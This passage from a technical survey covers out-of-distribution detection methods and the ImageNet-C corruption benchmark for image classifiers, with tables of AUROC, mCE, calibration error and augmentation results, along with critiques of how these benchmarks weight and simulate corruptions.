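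Equal probabilities leave the level of the logits free, since 0, 0, 0 and 9, 9, 9 both satisfy the second term. Liu and colleagues therefore train the energy directly, with a different penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{in}}\left[\max(0, E(x)-m_{\mathrm{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\left[\max(0, m_{\mathrm{out}}-E(x))^2\right]$$

An energy-based training loss penalises familiar images with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below another. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, sets both limits from the original classifier's energies for held-out familiar and unfamiliar images.

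In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, training on outliers reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0% for the MSP without outliers to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with energy training. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web.

The benefit of outlier exposure depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the test images. Zhang and colleagues used outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the OOD tests. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on similar-looking OOD images from 80.3% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure did slightly worse than the MSP baseline on easier OOD images, with an AUROC of 89.0% compared with 90.1%. Outlier exposure can also affect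 a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

### The OpenOOD comparison

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built OpenOOD, a common benchmark, because published results were hard to compare. Some papers reported results only on datasets that suited their method, and image preprocessing differed even between papers that used the same datasets. Scores on some benchmarks were already above 99%, which left almost no room to measure progress. The first version of OpenOOD covered 35 methods, including some from neighbouring fields.

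Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 covers 40 methods and sets stricter rules than the first version. For each classifier, it specifies the familiar test images, the OOD test images and a separate set of OOD images for tuning. Neither the tuning images nor any outliers used in training may share classes with the OOD test images. The first version allowed this overlap for training outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 also drops the resized test sets on which ODIN had done well, because visible processing artefacts made those images easy to detect.

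The tuning and test data are not fully separate. For ImageNet, the tuning images are 1,763 photographs from a collection called OpenImage-O, and the rest of that collection is one of the OOD tests. A developer who tunes a detector on the benchmark therefore uses images from the same source as some of the test images, which would not usually be possible in practice.

OpenOOD divides its OOD sets into near-OOD sets, which are hard to tell from the training classes, and far-OOD sets, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, near-OOD images show objects from other classes, while far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well detectors did on them, so the near-OOD sets are harder by definition.

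The table gives AUROCs for the methods described above, with a small residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1% | 91.0% | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
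| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

No detector is best on every benchmark. ASH has the highest AUROCs on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC is more than 12 points below the MSP's. KNN does better than the MSP on CIFAR-10 but worse on the near-OOD images in the ImageNet benchmark. On those images, the Mahalanobis distance is not far above chance, while the relative Mahalanobis distance does slightly better than the MSP.

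Progress on ImageNet has also been uneven. ASH improves on the 2016 baseline by 10.5 points on far-OOD images but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many earlier papers developed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets.

Changing the training images improved detection further. AugMix trains a classifier on blends of each picture with distorted copies of itself, to make it robust to corruption. It raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 76.0% to 77.5% for the MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH. Results also depended on the type of network. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches.

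### Counting corrupted images as familiar

In the standard test, all the familiar images come from the same source as the training data, so a detector can score well by flagging anything that looks different. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test checks for this by adding more varied images of known classes to the familiar set. It adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from its 15 corruptions and five severities, along with pictures in other artistic styles (ImageNet-R) and newly collected ordinary photographs (ImageNet-V2).

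When the ImageNet test included altered familiar images, the MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD images. Most detectors lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. The OOD images had not changed, so the whole drop came from the altered images' low scores.

Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault in the detectors, since a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog an unknown object. But the classifier in this test labelled only 54.4% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76.2% of the ordinary images, so many of the low scores fell on images it got wrong. A detector loses points in the full-spectrum test for flagging a foggy dog that the classifier labelled as a wolf, even though the flag prevented a mistake.

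A detector cannot flag every change in the input and also accept every altered image of a known class. The better choice depends on whether the operator wants alerts for all changes, only for new classes, or only for likely errors. A more robust classifier reduces this conflict because fewer altered images cause errors. With AugMix, accuracy on the enlarged set rose from 54.4% to 57.5%, and the MSP's near-OOD AUROC rose from 60.8% to 63.1%. The near-OOD AUROC of SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored template for each class, rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test.

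### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

Jaeger and colleagues argue that most papers on OOD detection state that their purpose is to prevent classification errors, but instead measure whether a detector can identify which dataset an image came from. They propose judging every detector by the classification errors it fails to flag.

Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, starting with those the detector scores highest, and risk is the error rate among the answers. The AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets three of four inputs right and the detector ranks the misclassified input third. The risk is 0 after one answer, 0 after two, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after four, which averages 14.6%. If the detector ranks that input last, the average is 6.3%.

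Unlike an AUROC for detecting errors, AURC also improves when a method makes the classifier more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, which adds a network trained to estimate confidence, with a softmax score averaged over several runs with random parts of the classifier switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC, but the averaging made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, at 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

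The next table gives AURCs for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Unfamiliar subtypes are members of a known broad class that were absent from the training data.

| Score | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Unfamiliar subtypes | New classes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.4% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 23.8% |
| Maximum logit | 2.4% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 2.1% | 8.3% | 15.8% | 21.9% |

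The Mahalanobis distance performs best on new classes, where every answer is wrong and flagging unfamiliar images is therefore the same task as flagging errors. On unfamiliar subtypes, its AURC is more than twice the MSP's (lower is better). The MSP also performs best on corrupted images, so its poor result in the full-spectrum test doesn't show that it detects errors poorly under corruption.

Jaeger and colleagues' measure suits systems that can hand an input to a person when the classifier is likely to be wrong. Under this measure, a detector's score does not improve if it gives early warning that a camera is failing.

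### Results from 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein found that many of the Mahalanobis distance's failures occur because the length of the feature vector varies widely in some networks, both between classes and within them. This violates the detector's assumption that the features of every class form a cloud of the same shape. Images with short feature vectors then get high familiarity scores whatever they show. Plain black or single-coloured images often have such vectors, so the detector accepts them.

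Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distances:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

Across the 44 ImageNet classifiers, this reduced the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it was the best method tested for 30 of them. With one image classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, the old version failed 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, while the new version failed none.

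The same experiments show how much the ranking of detectors depends on training. Müller and Hein included two classifiers with the ResNet-50 design that OpenOOD had used, each trained differently from OpenOOD's. One came from supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar features. The figures are FPR@95 averaged over OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets:

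| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | MSP | ASH | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 80.9% | 72.0% | 80.3% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Contrastive version | 78.7% | 54.0% | 40.6% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

On OpenOOD's own ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.2%, ASH did very well and the Mahalanobis distance did poorly. The Mahalanobis distance did better than ASH on the standard version tested here, but ASH was ahead again on the contrastive version. Across all 44 classifiers, ASH accepted an average of 90.7% of OOD images, close to the 95% expected from random scores. A detector's rank on one benchmark model is therefore weak evidence about how it will do on another, even one with the same architecture.

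CLIP also allows detection without a trained list of classes. A user supplies the class names as text, and the model computes how well the image matches each name. Maximum concept matching (MCM) treats the K similarities s₁ to s_K as logits:

$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

MCM is the MSP with a temperature τ, applied to CLIP. Liang, Hou and colleagues report that MCM generally separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than CLIP's maximum logit does. OpenOOD's ImageNet results show the opposite for an ordinary classifier. Liang, Hou and colleagues also observe that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar average logits in CLIP, so the softmax may lose little useful information by discarding that average.

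NegLabel uses CLIP's text input to supply the missing "none of these" option. It collects a large number of words that are far in meaning from the class names and compares the image with those as well. If n₁ to n_M are the similarities to these negative labels, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

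If the exponentials for the class names add up to 3 and those for the negative labels add up to 9, the score is 0.25. An image that fits several class names equally well can still score highly, whereas MCM would score it low. Liang, Hou and colleagues caution that methods using outside vocabularies generally work only for semantic shift. A blurred photo of a dog, for example, still matches "dog" better than any of the unrelated words.

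No detector is best everywhere, so recent work has tried to predict which one will suit a given classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on classifiers trained on four small or medium-sized image datasets. They judged each score by the errors left among the accepted answers, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend. Scores computed from the softmax probabilities, including the MSP, were the best at catching errors on ordinary images. For images of new classes, the results depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training data. In convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best when the difference was small, and scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as it grew. In fine-tuned transformers,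 scores that measure how poorly the main feature directions reconstruct an input, such as ViM, were among the best however large the difference was.

They then measured how tightly the features of each class cluster and how well they line up with the final layer's weights. A simple model used these measurements, which required no OOD images, to predict a shortlist of about eight promising detectors for each new classifier. They scored each shortlist by its shortfall, meaning how much worse its best detector did than the best of all 22 on an error measure similar to AURC. When they trained the predictor on one convolutional design and applied it to another, the average shortfall on the most distant images was 0.50, against 2.57 for the best single detector used for every classifier. Part of that gain came from having eight candidates, since random shortlists of the same size had a shortfall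 of 1.43. On 47 ImageNet classifiers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

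## The ImageNet-C experiments

In ImageNet-C, the classifier must label every image, however distorted, whereas a detector can reject difficult ones. The classifier's score depends on how often it is wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted one fixed set of distortions so that researchers could not change the test or report only the distortions that suited their method.

### Building the test images

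They wrote 15 algorithms, each of which imitates a common fault or condition, and added one extra type per group for tuning:

| Group | Corruptions in the test | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

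Most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C have a familiar cause. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, bit errors can cause impulse noise, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". This gives 75 versions of each of the 50,000 validation images, or 3.75 million pictures. Where possible, the algorithm also varies the corruption between pictures, so that no two fog clouds are the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved everything as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. They released smaller editions, including CIFAR-10-C, but in the first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks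 and Dietterich, 2018), they warned that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles distortions it has not seen before. People handle new distortions easily, such as an unfamiliar Instagram filter. A classifier trained on the 15 test corruptions could score well without this ability, so the 2018 version ruled out training on any of them. The 2019 version discourages it and asks researchers to state clearly if they did it. Researchers may use extra training images, standard cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise.

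### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

Here x is an image from the source D, y is its label, f is the classifier and c is a corruption from the set C. The inner term is the classifier's accuracy on images with one corruption. The outer term averages that accuracy over all corruptions, giving more weight to those that occur more often in the world.

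Research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, uses a minimum instead:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right)$$

The change δ must stay smaller than a budget b, and the attacker picks the most harmful one. As written, the formula uses a single δ for all images, but attackers normally use a classifier's gradients to compute a new one for each image. Unlike fog, which can be thick enough for anyone to see, an adversarial change is tailored to the classifier and is usually too small to notice.

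Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained some networks against common distortions and others against adversarial examples, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Good results on one measure are therefore weak evidence of good results on the other. The average is the natural measure for weather and worn lenses, since neither is chosen to cause errors, but it can hide a serious weakness. A classifier with 90% accuracy under 14 corruptions and 0% under fog still averages 84%.

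### Corruption error and mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012. Let E with subscripts s and c be the share of images a classifier gets wrong at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

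The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on all images, clean ones included. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

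Averaging this over the 15 corruptions gives the relative mCE. An example with invented errors for one corruption shows how the two measures can disagree:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 24% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 80% |

The corruption error is 65/80, or 81%. The relative corruption error is (65 − 24)/(80 − 43.5) = 41/36.5, or 112%. The new model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity, but corruption lowers its accuracy by 41 points, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet.

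### The 2019 results

The real networks showed the same pattern. All of those in the table trained only on clean ImageNet pictures:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
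| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% measures its errors relative to AlexNet's, not the share of corrupted images it mislabelled. Multiplying each of its 15 corruption errors by AlexNet's error rate for that corruption gives a plain average error of about 61%, compared with 79% for AlexNet.

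From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images, and that corruption robustness itself had barely changed and was still clearly below human level.

That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. A more accurate classifier has more points to lose, and AlexNet already had little accuracy left on several corruptions, with an error of 92.3% on impulse noise. Laugros and colleagues instead divide accuracy on distorted images by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure ResNet-50 is a substantial improvement, keeping about 51% of its accuracy on ImageNet-C compared with about 37% for AlexNet. The ratio is suited to judging how much of a system's usefulness survives. Someone who has promised a certain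 accuracy can use the difference to see how far the system will fall short.

The conclusion also does not hold for every network in the paper. DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine features from many layers or parallel paths, had relative mCEs well below 100%. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but had the lower mCE, so clean accuracy alone does not determine mCE. Within both families the larger network was more robust, and Hendrycks and Dietterich expected still larger ones to improve further. But Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested many later networks in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) and found that robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training data. The gains from very large models were negligible relative to the extra computation.

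ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, and changes to training and preprocessing had mixed effects on it. Adding training images repainted in other artistic styles, which makes texture a less reliable clue to the class, lowered the mCE to 69.3%. Evening out local contrast before classification lowered it to 74.5%, but removing noise first raised it to 82.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that denoising blurred away detail in images with other kinds of corruption. A benchmark of only noisy images might not have shown this harm.

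### ImageNet-P and flip rates

ImageNet-P, released with ImageNet-C, tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same under very small changes. It contains short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which a picture gradually slides, tilts, brightens or changes in one of seven other ways. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For one type of disturbance, if the label changes F times in total across m sequences of n frames, then

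$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{F}{m(n-1)}$$

If the predicted label changes three times in a 31-frame sequence, the flip probability is 10%. For noise, where successive frames are unrelated, each frame's label is compared with that of the clean first frame. The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbation types.

ResNet-18's prediction changed at 15.6% of steps when the image was growing or shrinking slightly. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate (mFR) of 58.0%, and ResNeXt-101 had 43.2%. A model with more stable predictions is not always more robust to corruption. VGG-19 had a better mFR than ResNet-18, at 66.9% against 72.8%, but a worse mean corruption error (mCE). The flip rate also ignores the correct label, so a classifier that assigns the same wrong label to every frame gets a perfect score.

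Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, produced one of the largest improvements. It cut flips by 41% on a version of the test with smaller images, even though other researchers had already broken it as a defence. A method can therefore fail against an attacker and still help with ordinary disturbances.

### Confidence on corrupted images

The mCE uses only the classifier's top choice and ignores its confidence. A fall in accuracy does less harm if confidence falls with it, because the system can then hand the doubtful cases to a person. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this happens. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into S groups B of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

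$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\right|$$

If a classifier is 90% confident on half its images and right on 70% of them, and 60% confident on the other half and right on 50% of those, the ECE is 15%.

They ran a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under 16 types of corruption at five severities. Besides the plain MSP they tried temperature scaling fitted on clean images, dropout (averaging many runs with random parts of the network switched off) and an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the corrupted test sets:

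| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MSP | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its calibration error grew quickly after that, because a single temperature chosen on clean images cannot adjust to the shift. The ensemble performed best as severity rose, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect. However, running and storing ten networks takes ten times the computation and memory of one.

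These networks were overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 models and found that calibration on ImageNet-C decayed more slowly in two newer, non-convolutional designs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but usually better calibrated on badly corrupted ones.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer networks such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on clean images, and that their ECE falls as corruption gets worse. This improvement is partly a coincidence: accuracy falls faster than confidence, which offsets the original underconfidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of clean images with an average confidence of 76%, and right on 60% of corrupted images with an average confidence of 58%. The gap between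 accuracy and confidence shrinks from nine points to two.

Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removes this accidental protection. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 9.4% to 1.6%. But EVA's ECE was 1.8 points higher with temperature scaling than without it at severity 4, and 3.4 points higher at severity 5. A developer who checks calibration only on clean images would choose the correction and not see that it can worsen calibration on corrupted images.

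Corruption also makes confidence thresholds less reliable. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) studies systems that give each image a set of possible labels, using a confidence threshold chosen on clean images. Under brightness corruption at severity 3, 84.1% of the sets contained the correct label. Under contrast corruption at severity 5, only 5.3% did, and 75.7% of images received no label at all. Giving no label is reasonable when an image is unreadable, and it prevented many errors here, but only about one in five of the images that did receive labels had the correct one in its set.

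The type of corruption matters as much as its strength. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 16 networks on satellite images. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated of them under simulated cloud but only average under motion blur. Under sensor noise, the networks' ranking by accuracy on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking at severity 3.

### Equal weights

The definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. No single set of frequencies is correct for every application, since snow affects traffic cameras but not indoor scanners. Equal weighting is a simple convention, but it gives noise and blur nearly half the total weight because they account for seven of the 15 types.

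Laugros and colleagues objected to this in 2019, pointing out that the benchmark doesn't include rotation, shifted objects or anything that blocks part of the view. They also showed that the noises largely duplicate one another. A network trained with speckle noise kept 97% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. Speckle noise is one of the four extra types that the 2018 version allowed for training, so a developer could follow that rule and still prepare a network for the noise in the test.

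A follow-up by the same group, *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), split the 15 types into eight that overlap heavily (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. It then compared a standard ResNet-50 with networks designed to be more robust. Border replaces the edge of the picture with a single shade, and obstruction covers a random square. All figures are corruption errors:

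| ResNet-50 version | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% | 73% | 53% | 63% |
| AugMix | 66% | 65% | 50% | 63% |
| ANT (trained on adversarial noise) | 60% | 68% | 58% | 71% |
| DeepAugment | 59% | 63% | 60% | 72% |

ANT gained 21 points on the overlapping types but only five on the rest. With all 15 types weighted equally, it has a lower mCE than AugMix, about 64% compared with 66%. The two methods would tie if the non-overlapping types, as a group, counted twice as much as the overlapping ones. ANT and DeepAugment also did worse than the standard network when something covered part of the picture, so a better mCE does not guarantee robustness to a fault the benchmark leaves out.

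### AlexNet and the severity scale

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions different weights. AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, so one extra point of error on brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise. In the relative mCE the ratio is 3.8, because AlexNet lost only 13 points of accuracy on brightness. AlexNet also lost little accuracy on JPEG compression, so a network that handles it less well can get a very high relative error. SqueezeNet, a very small network, had a relative error of 229% on JPEG compression.

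Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses an always-wrong baseline and averages over 19 corruptions, so its "mCE" is the average error rate. ResNet-50 would score about 61% on the usual 15 types this way and 76.7% by the original method, so two papers can report very different mCEs for the same network. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports mCE both ways, and notes that researchers have also used slightly different procedures to produce the images.

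The AlexNet division is meant to correct for unequal difficulty, and a severity level such as 3 has no common meaning across corruptions. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the corruptions to another set of photographs and measured how far each picture moved from its original, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. At severity 3, it was 26.7 decibels for JPEG compression and 9.7 for frost. For elastic distortion, it was 12.8 at severity 2 and 18.7 at severity 3, so the supposedly stronger setting changed the pixels less. Becker and colleagues caution that such measures describe the size of a change, not how hard it makes the task.

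At severity 5, the highest level, an image's label becomes doubtful. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, leaves this level out because the corruption often hides the object. The mCE includes it, so part of every classifier's score comes from images that a person might not recognise.

### Simulated weather

The fog in ImageNet-C is a computer-generated pattern laid over a flat photograph, and the frost is a picture of ice crystals blended into it. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A later benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, uses scene geometry to reproduce such effects.

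Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked the imitation against real weather. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene, trained them on ordinary driving pictures, and tested them on simulated corruptions at severity 3 and on photographs taken in snow, fog, rain and darkness. They then measured how well a model's score on one predicted its score on the other:

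| Simulated | Real | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so the name of a corruption is a poor guide to the conditions it represents. The average over all 15 corruption types predicted reasonably well which models perform best in bad conditions overall. This agrees with *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. However, because the correlation reflects the models' ranking rather than their error rates, a developer can use the benchmark to choose between two models but needs pictures taken in real fog to find out how often the chosen one will fail there.

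## Tests of whether the corruptions are still new to the model

ImageNet-C is meant to test how classifiers handle unforeseen damage to images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on its 15 corruptions. Training data can still contain very similar corruptions, either in artificially altered pictures or in photographs collected from the web. A classifier can also adapt to a corruption during the test.

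### Training on altered pictures

Augmentation means training a classifier on altered copies of its pictures as well as the originals. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced a method that became a standard entry in comparisons on ImageNet-C. It alters each training picture in three steps:

1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them one after another.
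2. Do this three times, and blend the three altered copies using random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original, again using a random weight.

If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three chains of operations, the new picture is

$$x_{\mathrm{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

where the weights w add up to one and m lies between zero and one. Long chains of operations soon make a picture unrecognisable, and blending keeps it close to the original.

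AugMix also changes the training loss. The network sees the original and two altered versions, and pays a penalty if its three sets of class probabilities differ. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three sets lie from their average M:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\mathrm{orig}}\Vert M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{1}\Vert M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{2}\Vert M]\right)$$

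KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

AugMix lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Before AugMix, this ResNet-50 was slightly worse than the one Hendrycks and Dietterich had tested. On CIFAR-10-C, altering the training images with random chains of operations cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and the full method cut it to 11.2%, so most of the benefit came from the variety of the training images.

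To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes to contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. DeepAugment, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced, also avoids the test corruptions. It passes each picture through a network built to compress or enlarge images, while randomly zeroing, negating or otherwise altering the network's weights and activations. The resulting picture is distorted but recognisable.

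AugMix leaves blur out of its operations, but it can still produce pictures that look much like motion blur, by blending a picture with copies shifted a few pixels sideways. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10, each on overlaid copies made with one type of operation, and tested them on motion blur. The classifiers trained with geometric operations did much better than an ordinary one, while those trained with colour operations did no better. With AugMix, the corruption error for motion blur on ImageNet-C fell from 84% to 66%, one of the largest drops for any corruption.

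Mintun and colleagues then measured the resemblance. They describe an alteration t by how it moves the features φ of an ordinary network, averaged over a sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\phi(t(x)) - \phi(x)\right]$$

The minimal sample distance is the gap between a corruption's average position and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

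Suppose there is only one feature, the corruption sits at 10, and three augmentations sit at 0, 3 and 9. The augmentations average 4, which is 6 away from the corruption, but the minimal sample distance is 1.

They used the closest sample because a network needs few examples to learn a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise's share of the mixture was almost zero. The distance between the averages grew steadily as that share shrank, so it predicted the error poorly.

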